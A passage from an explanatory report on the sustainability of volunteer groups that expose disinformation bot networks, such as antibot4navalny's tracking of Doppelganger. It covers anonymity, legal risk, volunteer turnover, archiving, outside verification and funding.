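But anonymity also keeps readers from knowing who pays a volunteer, or whether two groups that confirm each other's findings have the same members. An influence operation could invent a volunteer tracker to accuse its opponents. Readers can largely avoid these problems when the evidence is public. The Record, for instance, added a clarification that antibot4navalny was not the first to identify Doppelganger, which anyone could confirm from earlier reports. The group's leader also believed it had one of the three largest collections of data on Doppelganger's bots, which is much harder to check because other groups don't publish everything they hold.

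A lawsuit may also reveal an anonymous investigator's identity. X obtained a court order for the names of Media Matters' employees. A company that sued a pseudonymous investigator could similarly ask a court to make an email provider identify them, and the investigator might not have the money to contest the request.

Volunteers' most immediate shortage is time. The leader of one volunteer group, who was its only full-time member, spent 80 percent of their time compiling findings, pitching stories to journalists and writing posts for followers. The rest was for finding patterns and automating routine tasks. For several months, though, the leader had spent no time exposing new networks. The team mostly recorded what known bots did each night. Software could have done much of that, but the group couldn't afford it.

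A project that depends on one volunteer is fragile even if nobody attacks it. If that volunteer has, for example, a 20 percent chance of quitting in any year, the project has about a 51 percent chance of lasting three years. If a second volunteer could take over, and each was equally likely to quit and decided independently, the chance that at least one would still be there after three years would be about 76 percent. The benefit would probably be smaller because both might quit for the same reason, such as losing access to data. The second volunteer also needs the passwords, the saved posts and written instructions, or the project may still end when the first one leaves.

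### Ways to make the work last

Antibot4navalny collected more than 3,500 articles promoted by Doppelganger's bots, along with related evidence, and offered the data to journalists. If a university or library held a copy, other people could continue the work after the volunteers stopped. Keeping copies in two countries would be safer, since a university can close a lab too, as Stanford's experience shows. The archive should record how the group chose its accounts as well as the posts themselves, so that successors can tell whether the operation changed or the volunteers started watching different accounts.

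Outside checks can partly make up for volunteers' anonymity. A partner such as AFP or Clemson, which have both worked with antibot4navalny, can repeat part of the analysis before publication. It could also learn a volunteer's identity and sources of income in confidence, then tell readers that it had checked them. The volunteers would have to trust the partner to protect that information from hackers and courts, so some will reasonably refuse.

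Groups can also share legal costs. The coalition's visa lawsuit challenged one policy on behalf of many researchers, with lawyers from the Knight Institute and another nonprofit, Protect Democracy. A foreign researcher who was afraid to sue could benefit without appearing in court. In the Media Matters case against the Federal Trade Commission, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed a joint brief supporting Media Matters, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Such briefs are free for the group they support, but they don't cover its own legal fees.

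Legal funds can help with that, though they turn most applicants away. In mid-2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports legal action on digital rights, funded 16 of 86 applications. The fund's *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights* (2026) explains that an outside panel now chooses the cases instead of the fund. A similar fund for investigators would need money set aside for urgent defence, because someone who has just been sued can't wait for the next round of grants.

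Having several donors protects a group's independence as well as its budget. If no donor provides more than a fifth of its income, the group can lose any one of them and keep at least 80 percent. But the donors must also be independent of each other. A European nonprofit whose three donors were all American agencies could have lost all of them after one election. Local donations, foundations in different countries and small contributions from readers are less likely to disappear together. The group should publish a list of its donors so readers can check whether it avoids investigating them.

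Newsrooms could also help fund investigators. Media outside Russia quoted antibot4navalny in about 60 stories in just over six months. The group's leader said that most outlets expected researchers to work only for publicity, though they routinely pay photo agencies and freelance reporters. At $300 a story, the group would have earned about $18,000, which might have paid for some of the automation it needed. Newsrooms should pay for hours worked, not for how dramatic the finding is, or volunteers will have a reason to exaggerate.
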